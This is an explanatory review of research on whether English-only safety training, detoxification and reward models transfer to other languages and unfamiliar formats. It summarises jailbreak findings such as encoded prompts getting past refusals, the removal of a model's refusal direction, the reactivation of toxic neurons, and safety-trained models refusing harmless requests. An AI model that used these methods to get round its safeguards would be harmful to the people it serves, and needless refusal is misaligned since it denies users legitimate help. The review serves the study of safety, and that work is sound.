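# Evidence that safety training can generalize more broadly than expected

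## Safety training and why it was expected to transfer poorly

Safety training makes a language model less likely to produce harmful output or take harmful actions. It uses far less data than the rest of training, and the published examples are mostly English questions that a person might type into a chatbot. People then use the model in dozens of languages and for writing code, summarizing long documents and running software tools as an agent. These uses are out-of-distribution for the safety training, meaning they differ from its data in language, format, domain or task.

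Many studies have found that safety training becomes less effective or fails in settings its data did not cover, and an argument from 2023 explains why one would expect this. In other experiments, training only on English or on a single narrow subject also improved behavior in languages and tasks absent from the data.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict each fragment of text from the ones before it, typically across trillions of words and word fragments. Most of the model's abilities start here, including some that nobody set out to teach, such as reading a minor language or an obscure file format. The resulting model completes text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of red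 teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), notes that this tendency does not always suit the tasks people have in mind.

The next stage is instruction tuning. The developer trains the model further on example conversations that pair an instruction with a good response, until the model answers questions instead of continuing the text.

Preference tuning uses a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, and trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on these pairs. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a dataset of this type for 12 European languages, with more than 4,000 pairs in each. Each record contains a harmful question, a refusal marked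 as chosen and a harmful answer marked as rejected.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and a second model, the reward model, scores them. The reward model has learned its scoring from preference data. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

objective = reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

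A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Safety training can happen at any stage after pretraining. A developer can add refusals to the example conversations, mark refusals as preferred in the pairs, or use a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

### What safety data look like

Companies seldom publish their safety data, but open datasets give some idea of what it contains. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 of them, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 were entirely in English and 10 entirely in Chinese. 88 consisted of chat-style questions and instructions, and most of the 144 used fairly simple prompts rather than the elaborate ones people write to get around a model's refusals. Researchers had built 112 of the datasets for evaluation and only six specifically as good examples for training, so the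 review is better evidence about how the field tests models than about what it trains them on. Two years later, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) still described existing safety datasets as heavily centered on English, in culture as well as language.

The published training recipe for the open model OLMo 3 looks much the same. According to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), it combines two datasets. WildJailbreak contains harmful and adversarial prompts that teach refusal, and CoCoNot covers when a model should decline and when it should not.

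### The mismatch argument

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard reason to expect safety training to transfer poorly. Pretraining data are much larger and more varied than safety data, so a model acquires many abilities that the safety data never exercise. Instruction-following extends to those abilities but refusal may not, so the model may answer a harmful request if it comes in an unfamiliar form that the model can understand but was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalization.

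Wei and colleagues tested models on 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. When the prompts were in plain text, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of them and Claude v1.3 to none. When the prompts and answers were in a standard computer encoding of text, the rates rose to 34% and 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, but mostly because it could not read the encoding. 91% of its responses were too unclear to count either way. The gap opened in the more capable models because they could use the encoding. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They mentioned earlier claims that safety training generalizes across languages, and advised caution about how far to expect it to generalize.

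The argument gives a persuasive reason to expect safety training to generalize less far than ability, but it doesn't predict the size of the shortfall, which in Korean, for example, could be 5% or 95%. The evidence for it came from attacks, which are inputs chosen because they seem likely to make safety training fail, and encoded text is a much stranger input than an ordinary Korean sentence. The companies also kept their training data secret, so Wei and colleagues could confirm the explanation only indirectly. And a small dataset can have a large effect, since fine-tuning a model only on insecure code can make it broadly harmful, a result known as emergent misalignment.

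Some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) have a different cause. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues called this failure "competing objectives". It can happen with plain English prompts, well within the range covered by the safety training data, so a successful jailbreak is not always a failure of transfer.

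Later work has documented many actual failures of transfer. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early multilingual benchmark, found some evidence that English safety training generalizes, but not enough to make safety work in other languages unnecessary. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably. The causes they list include uneven pretraining coverage and a shortage of preference data from native speakers. Missing safety data cannot fully explain the failures, because *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported little or no improvement from safety tuning done directly in low-resource languages, those with little text in the pretraining data. Failures also occur within a single language. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, in *The Structural Safety Generalization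 Problem*, found them when a request kept its meaning but changed its structure, for example by stretching over several turns of conversation. Long, Peng and colleagues, in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, found them when playful rewriting rules changed the surface of a request but left it readable.

### How a transfer experiment works

A transfer experiment starts with a deliberately narrow training set. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They left out all other kinds of preference data, which might also have changed the model's behavior. A change in behavior in a language absent from the tuning data is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

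The held-out test measures a model's behavior where the training set had no examples. Li and colleagues gave their models about 1,000 toxic prompts from a multilingual benchmark, in 17 languages, and scored 25 continuations of each prompt before and after tuning. Test prompts should not be closely related to training prompts, because a model could then do well by memorizing. To guard against this, Krasnodębska and colleagues grouped samples across languages, within each attack style and crime category, before assigning them to training or test. Their test set has 1,400 prompts per language, 100 for each of 14 kinds of hazard.

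Comparing a model before and after safety training does not isolate the effect of the safety examples, because any further training can change how safe a model is. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning a safe model on new languages weakened its safety even though the new data were harmless. Researchers can address this with a matched control, a second model given the same training except for the safety examples. Yoon and colleagues made such a pair from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained. They trained both copies on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The match is close but imperfect. The ordinary instructions were in six languages, so the two copies also differed in how much non-English text they had seen.

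Suppose a model gives harmful output on half of the English test prompts and half of those in another language, and a researcher then tunes it on English safety data.

| Invented example | Before tuning | After tuning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Other language | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The share of the improvement that carried over is the fall in the other language divided by the fall in English, or 30 ÷ 40 = 75%. Suppose also that a matched control, tuned on ordinary instructions, fell from 50% to 45% in both languages. Then five points of each fall were not due to the safety examples, and the share becomes 25 ÷ 35, or about 71%.

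The same table also shows that, after tuning, the model is twice as likely to produce harmful output in the other language as in English. Some of the disagreement in this literature arises because some studies report the fall in harmful output, which sounds like a success, while others report the remaining gap, which sounds like a failure.

Before tuning, the smaller of the two models that Krasnodębska and colleagues used gave harmful answers to about 75% of the test prompts in English but only 26% in German. The German rate could therefore fall by at most 26 percentage points, about a third of the possible fall in English. When starting rates differ this much, it is fairer to compare the proportion of harmful answers eliminated in each language than the fall in percentage points.

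### Three ways a result can mislead

**The held-out language may have been in the tuning data.** The simplest case is stray foreign text in an English dataset, most of which language-identification software can filter out. Earlier training is harder to rule out. Many experiments begin with a released chat model that its maker has already safety-trained, in languages the maker may not disclose. A little English tuning could then revive refusals the model had already learned, which would look like transfer. Yoon and colleagues saw a possible trace of such training in Llama 3.3. Thai, the only non-English language in their test that the model officially supports, showed a slightly higher gain in safety than the others.

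Krasnodębska and colleagues started from Llama models whose refusals other developers had disabled. The disabling method finds and removes a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. This sharply increases harmful output, but some effects of the earlier safety training may remain. It is cleaner to start from a model with no training after pretraining, as Yoon and colleagues did for their matched pair.

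**The model became less fluent.** A model that starts producing gibberish in a language will score as safer in that language, because gibberish is harmless. If 10 of the 30 points in the invented example came from answers becoming nonsense, only 20 points would reflect better behavior, and the share carried over would drop from three quarters to half.

Measurements on real models show that harmful answers can become much less common without an increase in refusals, because more answers are unusable. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave harmful requests to models that could fetch web pages. In the four smallest models, harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25% of responses, while unusable answers rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0%. The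 study compared languages rather than a model before and after tuning, and an automated judge sorted the answers without human checking. But a transfer experiment that counts only harmful output also can't distinguish refusals from unusable answers. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, found the same pattern in ten African languages and named it "incidental non-assistance". They warn that ignoring language quality may lead researchers to overestimate safety.

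The usual precaution is to measure fluency along with harm. Li and colleagues used a separate language model to score how natural each continuation was, and measured how varied the wording was. Researchers sometimes have to drop a language. Yoon and colleagues left Korean out of their matched comparison because their small models produced broken Korean on many prompts.

**The model began refusing everything.** A model that refuses every request produces no harmful output in any language. In the invented example, it would score 0% in both languages, which would look like perfect transfer even though the model would be useless. Safety training commonly causes milder forms of over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that will not explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

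Researchers check for over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* pairs harmful prompts with closely matched harmless versions in 60 languages, so a model has to tell the two apart to do well. Counting refusals still misses some of the damage to a model's answers. On two of the three sets of harmless prompts that Yoon and colleagues used, most of the released models refused barely more often than copies with their refusals disabled. But a judge comparing the answers often preferred the copies' answers, mainly because they were more practical and covered more of the question.

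## Experiments with English instruction tuning and reward models in other languages

Early evidence that English training could carry over to other languages came from work on making models helpful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. More than 96% of the tuning data was in English, but InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. In one example, both models were asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog. GPT-3 wrote more story requests in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. OpenAI's researchers had picked the prompt to illustrate the behavior and did not measure how often it occurred. The small non-English part of the tuning data could have contributed to InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions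 in other languages.

### Controlled tests of instruction tuning

Two studies from early 2024 controlled the language of the tuning data. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned Llama 2, a model pretrained mostly on English, with 15,000 English instructions. They gave it tasks in English, French, Portuguese and Russian, and fluent speakers rated the answers from 0 to 2. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 1.77 for helpfulness in English and 1.35 in the other languages. Its answers in those languages were mostly fluent and in the right language, but they averaged 1.46 for factual accuracy, compared with 1.80 in English. For example, the model explained the rules of American sports well in English but often made them up in the other languages.

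The result depended on the training settings and the dataset. When each training update was too large, the model began mixing languages in its answers. After tuning on LIMA, a smaller set of 1,000 carefully chosen English examples, the same model often answered in the wrong language. It scored 1.60 for helpfulness in English but only 0.94 in other languages, a gap that an English-only evaluation would have missed.

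More English data can also hurt if the tasks are narrow. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a model tuned on a full set of English hate-speech tasks generally did worse in other languages than before tuning, while a version tuned on only 1,000 examples from each dataset could do better. Chirkova and Nikoulina's 15,000 instructions covered a much wider range of tasks, which may be why their larger set helped.

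Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, translated 4,640 English examples into 11 languages and tuned a separate copy of Google's PaLM 2 on each of the 12 versions. A larger model compared each copy's answers with those of the copy tuned on the test language, so a score of 50% meant the two were rated equally good. The English-tuned copy had the highest average. Even the copy with the lowest average, tuned on Hindi, scored above 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages.

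Shaham and colleagues then replaced 1% of the English examples, about 40, with examples in the other 11 languages. Answers in those languages improved substantially. When the replacements covered only five languages, answers also improved in six languages absent from the tuning data. Dividing the full set of examples among four languages raised the average score in unseen languages to nearly 50%, and adding more languages improved it little.

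The forty examples probably helped the model apply what it had learned in English to languages it already knew from pretraining, since forty examples are too few to teach a model Finnish or Swahili. Shaham and colleagues found no strong link between the amount of transfer and either the similarity of two languages or their share of the pretraining data. They thought PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining explained why their models consistently answered in the right language. But Chirkova and Nikoulina mostly got the same behavior from an English-centered model when they used enough data and well-chosen settings.

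### How a reward model learns

Collecting preference data in every language is expensive because people have to judge the answers, so researchers tested whether a reward model trained in one language could score answers in another.

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

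P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. If training widens the difference to 3, the probability rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. If the two scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

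The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 produce the same loss as 2 and 1. For this reason, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores to a fixed average before using them. This property also matters in multilingual use, because a reward model could add five points to every Hindi response without changing its loss.

### Reusing a reward model in another language

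*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar et al., 2024) tested reward models on summarization and dialog. For summarization, it trained one reward model in each of six languages (German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese). Because the data were good-or-bad ratings of single summaries, it used a simpler loss than Bradley-Terry. For dialog, it used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of chatbot replies in English, Spanish and Russian. In the main experiments, the model writing the answers had already learned the task from examples in the target language, so only the judgment of quality had to transfer across languages.

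Wu and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. For best-of-n selection, they left the model unchanged, had it generate 64 answers to each prompt, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. Reinforcement learning worked poorly for dialog, so the main dialog results come from best-of-n selection.

Human judges then compared these summaries with ones the model wrote before a reward model was used. The table shows how often they preferred the new summary, with 50% meaning no improvement.

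| Language of the reward model | English summaries, best of 64 | English summaries, reinforcement learning | Spanish summaries, best of 64 | Spanish summaries, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| English | 60.9% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 62.6% | 58.7% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 51.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 61.8% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
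| Vietnamese | 52.3% | 66.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |

In English dialog, the win rate was 71.4% with the Spanish reward model and 67.6% with the English one. In Spanish dialog, it was 52.0% with the English reward model and 56.4% with the Spanish one.

Across both tasks, the human judges compared 22 combinations in which the reward model came from a different language. The win rate was above 50% in all of them, and in 12 it was higher than with the target language's own reward model. Each of those 12 leads is small enough to be chance, since the judges made only 100 or 250 comparisons per combination. Better evidence that a reward model from another language can outperform the target language's own comes from two AI judges, PaLM 2 and GPT-4, which compared many more summaries. With best-of-n selection, both rated the English reward model above the target language's own in all five other languages.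 In Russian, for example, PaLM 2 gave the English reward model a win rate of 70.7% and the Russian one 63.6%. The AI judges also found a few failures. PaLM 2 preferred German summaries picked by the Vietnamese reward model only 46.5% of the time, so the selection had made them slightly worse.

### Why a foreign reward model sometimes did better

Wu and colleagues suggested that a reward model picks up accidental cues from its own language. For example, a Spanish reward model might favor certain Spanish words that happened to be common in highly rated answers. A model trained on its scores to write Spanish would then learn to overuse those words. An English reward model has similar quirks, but for English words, which seldom appear in Spanish text.

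The evidence for this is weak. Word counts explained about 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores for text in its training language and 63% for text in another language. Wu and colleagues also trained new reward models on data translated into the target language. Their average win rate was 57.5%, slightly below the 58.8% of the foreign-language originals, but translation errors could account for the difference.

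Several other factors did not explain the pattern. A reward model's accuracy at predicting human ratings was a poor predictor of how much it would improve summaries in another language. The amount of training data did not explain the pattern, as the Vietnamese reward model had just over half as many examples as the English one. Grammatical similarity between languages did not explain it either.

Length may account for some of the transfer in dialog, since a reward model could apply a preference about length to Spanish replies without understanding Spanish. Choosing between two Spanish replies by length alone matched human preferences 68.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the English reward model. The dialog reward models agreed with the length rule more often than their accuracy would predict, though far from always.

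*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on 86,000 English preference pairs with reward models trained on the same pairs machine-translated into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. The English-trained models were more accurate in all four languages, by an average of 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the language and the starting model. They were also more accurate on every set of safety comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point. In Chinese chat, however, they were 11 to 14 points worse.

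Hong and colleagues proposed that English training does less damage to what a multilingual model already knows. They found that training in other languages, especially Korean, made the model's internal representations of different languages more alike, while English training changed them less. But the English reward models were trained on original text, while the others were trained on machine translations. Poor translations could have caused both the changed representations and the lower accuracy of the non-English models.

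*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), from the same month, reported less encouraging results. It compared each reward model's accuracy in English with its accuracy in 23 other languages. Conventional reward models lost more than 8% on average, while chat models prompted to act as judges lost about 3%. On safety comparisons, nine of the ten best models lost between 3 and 12 points. The two studies are compatible because an English reward model can be more accurate in Korean than a Korean reward model is, yet less accurate in Korean than in English.

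### Tests since 2025

Later studies have confirmed that reward models transfer, but unevenly. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), reward models trained on English forum preferences were 57% to 68% accurate on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Guessing would give 50%, and the model without this training reached 51% to 60%. The largest gain was 17 points, for simple explanations in Chinese, while accuracy on Korean science answers did not improve.

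*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) compared an English reward model with one trained on real multilingual conversations, which avoid the problem of translated training data. The English model was more accurate on average across the languages tested, although the two models differed in more than their training language. The English model was an implicit reward model, meaning a language model tuned with a method such as DPO. Its score for a response depends on how much more probable tuning made that response.

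Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explained why implicit reward models may transfer less well than conventional, or explicit, ones:

explicit score = u · h

implicit score = β × ln(probability after tuning ÷ probability before tuning)

Here h is the list of numbers with which the model internally represents the prompt and response, and u is a list of learned weights. If training changes only u, then a training step on one pair changes the explicit score of a new response in proportion to

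h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

If the model represents a Spanish answer much like its English equivalent, training that raises the English answer's score will also raise the Spanish answer's score. An implicit score depends more on the exact words and word fragments, and a translation shares few of these with the original.

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on English chat preferences, then tested them on paraphrases and on French and Spanish translations. The explicit models' accuracy fell more, from 75.2% to 66.5%, but stayed above that of the implicit models, which fell from 64.6% to 60.2%. On math and code, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% accuracy compared to 62.1% for the explicit models, so an advantage across languages does not necessarily carry over to new subjects.

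Low-resource languages remain harder for reward models. *Relic* (2025) warned that reward models trained on high-resource languages can give inaccurate scores in low-resource Indian languages. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI judges do not generalize well from English, so they trained one on 72 languages, and it outperformed much larger models on multilingual tests. General progress has also helped. *CroCo* (2026) found that two newer models were more accurate than the earlier ones on Gureja and colleagues' benchmark.

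Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared reward model scores for the same responses in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web, a problem that this kind of accuracy does not reveal. They applied one cutoff to every language, set so that about half of all responses would pass. Even where a reward model ranked pairs with more than 95% accuracy, the share of responses that passed differed by up to 34 percentage points between languages. In one case, a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed. The model had correctly ranked a better answer higher in both languages.

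The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because a bonus shared by every response in a language cancels out. The bonus also cancels out when best-of-n selection chooses among answers in the same language, so the finding does not undermine Wu and colleagues' results. The finding matters much more for a safety filter with one cutoff for all languages, which would let through more harmful text in low-resource languages.

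### From helpfulness to safety

Developers often teach safety with the same kind of preference pairs and loss as summarization. If English comparisons can train a reward model to identify good Spanish summaries, they could plausibly also train it to prefer refusals of harmful requests in Spanish. Hong and colleagues' English reward models chose the better response in 83% to 89% of translated safety comparisons. But a model that writes answers may not refuse as reliably as a reward model can rank refusals.

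Transfer of helpfulness could make a model less safe. Under the mismatch argument, we should expect failures where instruction-following generalizes further than refusal, and most of these experiments measured only instruction-following. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness when training InstructGPT, and the model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. If such a model improves at French, it also becomes more useful to someone making a harmful request in French.

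Human raters in Chirkova and Nikoulina's study gave average harmlessness scores of 2.00 out of 2 in English and 1.98 in the other languages. But the prompts were mostly everyday tasks, such as writing an email or giving advice, so the model had little to refuse. Testing whether harmlessness transfers across languages requires toxic or harmful prompts in languages missing from the tuning data, as in the experiments on English-only detoxification and refusal training.

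## Experiments with English-only detoxification

Detoxification makes a model less likely to continue text with insults, threats or obscenity. To detoxify a model in a new language, developers usually needed toxic and non-toxic examples in that language, which they often got by translating English ones. Li and colleagues instead tuned six models only on English pairs of toxic and non-toxic examples, and each model's average toxicity across 17 languages fell by more than half.

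### The training pairs and the DPO loss

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had built the 24,576 pairs for an English-only study of GPT-2. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia rather than requests. The preferred response was GPT-2's own most likely continuation. To get the rejected response, Lee and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to push GPT-2 toward toxic words as it generated text. No person wrote or ranked the continuations.

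The training method was DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the usual reinforcement learning objective, reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. They showed that the model that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

probability before tuning × e^(reward ÷ β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

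reward = β × ln(probability after tuning ÷ probability before tuning) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula and leaves the implicit score described earlier. Writing s for that score, the loss for one pair is

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(s(preferred) − s(rejected))))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the language model's own scores, so training needs no separate reward model. Both scores start at zero because the model has not yet changed, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the non-toxic continuation and divides the probability of the toxic one by 1,000. With β at 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used, the scores differ by 0.76 and the loss falls to 0.38.

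Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(s(preferred) − s(rejected)))

In the example this factor falls from 0.50 to 0.32, so a pair affects training less once the model separates its two continuations well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. Unlike DPO, ordinary fine-tuning on good text raises the probability of such text but never shows the model a toxic continuation to avoid.

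### Results in 17 languages

The test prompts came from the RTP-LX benchmark. Professional translators translated some from English, and others were written to provoke toxicity specific to one culture. About 40% of the prompts contain toxic words. Li and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, each 20 tokens (words or word fragments) long. Perspective API, an automatic scorer from the company Jigsaw, rated each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader would be to find it toxic, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

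The main measure was the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations is toxic. This is demanding because a prompt would fail about 40% of the time if each continuation had a 2% chance of being toxic, and about 5% of the time even if that chance were 0.2%.

| Model | At least one toxic continuation, before | After | Perplexity, before and after | Share of distinct words, before and after |
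|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7, 23.7 | 0.520, 0.487 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6, 25.4 | 0.518, 0.522 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1, 21.6 | 0.513, 0.520 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3, 17.0 | 0.569, 0.530 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3, 19.9 | 0.527, 0.475 |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8, 18.3 | 0.509, 0.428 |

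Including English among the 17 languages cannot explain much of the fall. Even if mGPT's English rate had dropped to zero, the average for the other 16 languages would be only 4.1%. Earlier safety training is also an unlikely explanation, because every model except Aya-23 had only been pretrained. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were pretrained mostly on English, and the effect still carried over to other languages.

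The larger models improved less, probably in part because of how Li and colleagues trained them. They adjusted all the parameters of the two smallest models. For the other four, they trained only small add-on matrices, which amount to less than 2% of the parameters and take less memory to train. When they used add-ons for the smaller BLOOM model, it stayed more toxic than when they adjusted all its parameters.

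The results cover no low-resource languages, since Perspective API does not support them, and Li and colleagues did not analyze how much culture-specific toxicity fell. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reported that Perspective API overstates the toxicity of German text. A consistent bias like this distorts comparisons between languages much more than comparisons of one language before and after tuning. Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and exact replications will be impossible after that.

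### Fluency and diversity

Perplexity, the fluency score, is lower when a continuation is more predictable. It rose by 13% to 37% after tuning. Some increase would occur even if the writing were just as good, because abuse is the most predictable continuation of an abusive prompt, and a model that changes the subject will have higher perplexity. Li and colleagues also found that larger training updates removed more toxicity but raised perplexity further.

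Wording became less varied in four of the six models, most of all in Aya-23, and very slightly more varied in the two BLOOM models. The models seem to have kept their general abilities. The larger BLOOM model's scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese all changed by less than one point, but Li and colleagues didn't run this check on the other models.

In one published example, the prompt is a threat to kill gay people. Before tuning, mGPT continued it with more threats or insults in English, Chinese and Spanish. After tuning, the English and Spanish continuations closed the quotation and attributed the threat to a speaker, as a news story would. The Chinese continuation stayed in the first person, and the speaker promised to judge the victims. None of the three continuations included an objection to the threat.

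### Neurons that work in many languages

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Every layer of a language model adds something to the list of numbers that represents each token. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block made up of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector, which is what it adds:

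activation = f(key · current representation)

output of the MLP = sum over all neurons of (activation × value)

The function f passes large positive numbers through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero, so a neuron contributes a lot only when the current representation points in roughly the same direction as the neuron's key. Researchers can rank the words a neuron makes more likely by multiplying its value vector by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token.

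To find neurons linked to toxicity in mGPT, Li and colleagues first trained a probe on English comments only. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal representation of a comment to estimate whether it is toxic. It was right on 94% of held-out comments, but labeling every comment non-toxic would have been right on about 90%. They then ranked mGPT's 196,608 neurons by how closely each value vector pointed in the probe's direction and kept the top 100. Of these, 36 had a positive average activation while the model continued toxic English prompts.

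Many of the 36 neurons' value vectors promote related words in several languages at once. One promotes words about pornography in languages including English, Malay, Arabic and Russian. The labels are rough, however. Li and colleagues could not assign a theme to at least ten of the neurons, and one that they labeled as sexual content mostly promotes ordinary words for women and girls. Suppressing that neuron might also make a model less likely to mention women.

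A neuron can be associated with toxic text without causing it, so the next experiment altered the neurons' activations directly. Raising the activations of four sexual-content neurons made mGPT complete the words "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The researchers had selected these neurons, about 0.02% of the total, using only English text.

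Before tuning, toxic prompts in many languages activated the 36 neurons. After English DPO, the neurons' average activation was lower in all 17 languages. Li and colleagues concluded that the detoxification transferred because English training had suppressed neurons that the languages share.

Experiments on other models suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tuned GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral on the same 24,576 pairs. They then took each original model and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to the activations they had after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small changes across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved toward it, for a net reduction. Copying the changes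 in all the neurons that moved away from toxicity reduced it more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two. Similarly, *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) found that deleting the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered toxicity scores by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.

These results are compatible. Li and colleagues chose how far to push the 36 neurons, while Yang and colleagues moved neurons only as far as DPO did. A few neurons may be able to control toxicity even if DPO mostly works through others. Yang and colleagues used only English prompts and did not study mGPT, so how much the shared neurons contribute to cross-lingual transfer is unknown. But transfer doesn't require a small set of neurons. If a model represents toxic text similarly in English and Spanish, a change spread over thousands of neurons should affect both languages.

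DPO also preserves a model's ability to write toxic text. Lee and colleagues found that tuning barely changed GPT-2's parameters and left its toxic value vectors intact. The model had learned to avoid activating these vectors, and the researchers could easily make it toxic again by reactivating them.

### Which languages improved most

Toxicity fell less in some languages than in others. Li and colleagues suspected that transfer depends on how similarly a model represents English and the other language, and they measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts available in every test language and recorded mGPT's internal representation of each version. For a Korean prompt, for example, they looked for the English prompt with the closest representation and counted a success if it was the translation. They repeated this at every layer and averaged the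 success rates.

Toxicity, measured by the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, fell by a larger percentage in languages with higher retrieval accuracy. The correlation was 0.73 in mGPT, so retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages. It was 0.59 and 0.66 in the smaller and larger BLOOM models and 0.78 in Llama 2. In mGPT, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which were also the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of similar representations from the effect of having more data.

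*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) compared the two explanations on newer models. A language's share of a large web crawl, a proxy for pretraining data, correlated moderately with the reduction in toxicity in every model except the Aya ones. Similarity of representations predicted the reduction only in Gemma 2 9B and its pretrained version, and the relationship was reversed in Aya Expanse. The paper measured similarity by the angle between representations instead of by retrieval accuracy, so this was not an exact replication. Still, the amount of pretraining data looks like the more reliable predictor.

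### Later tests of the result

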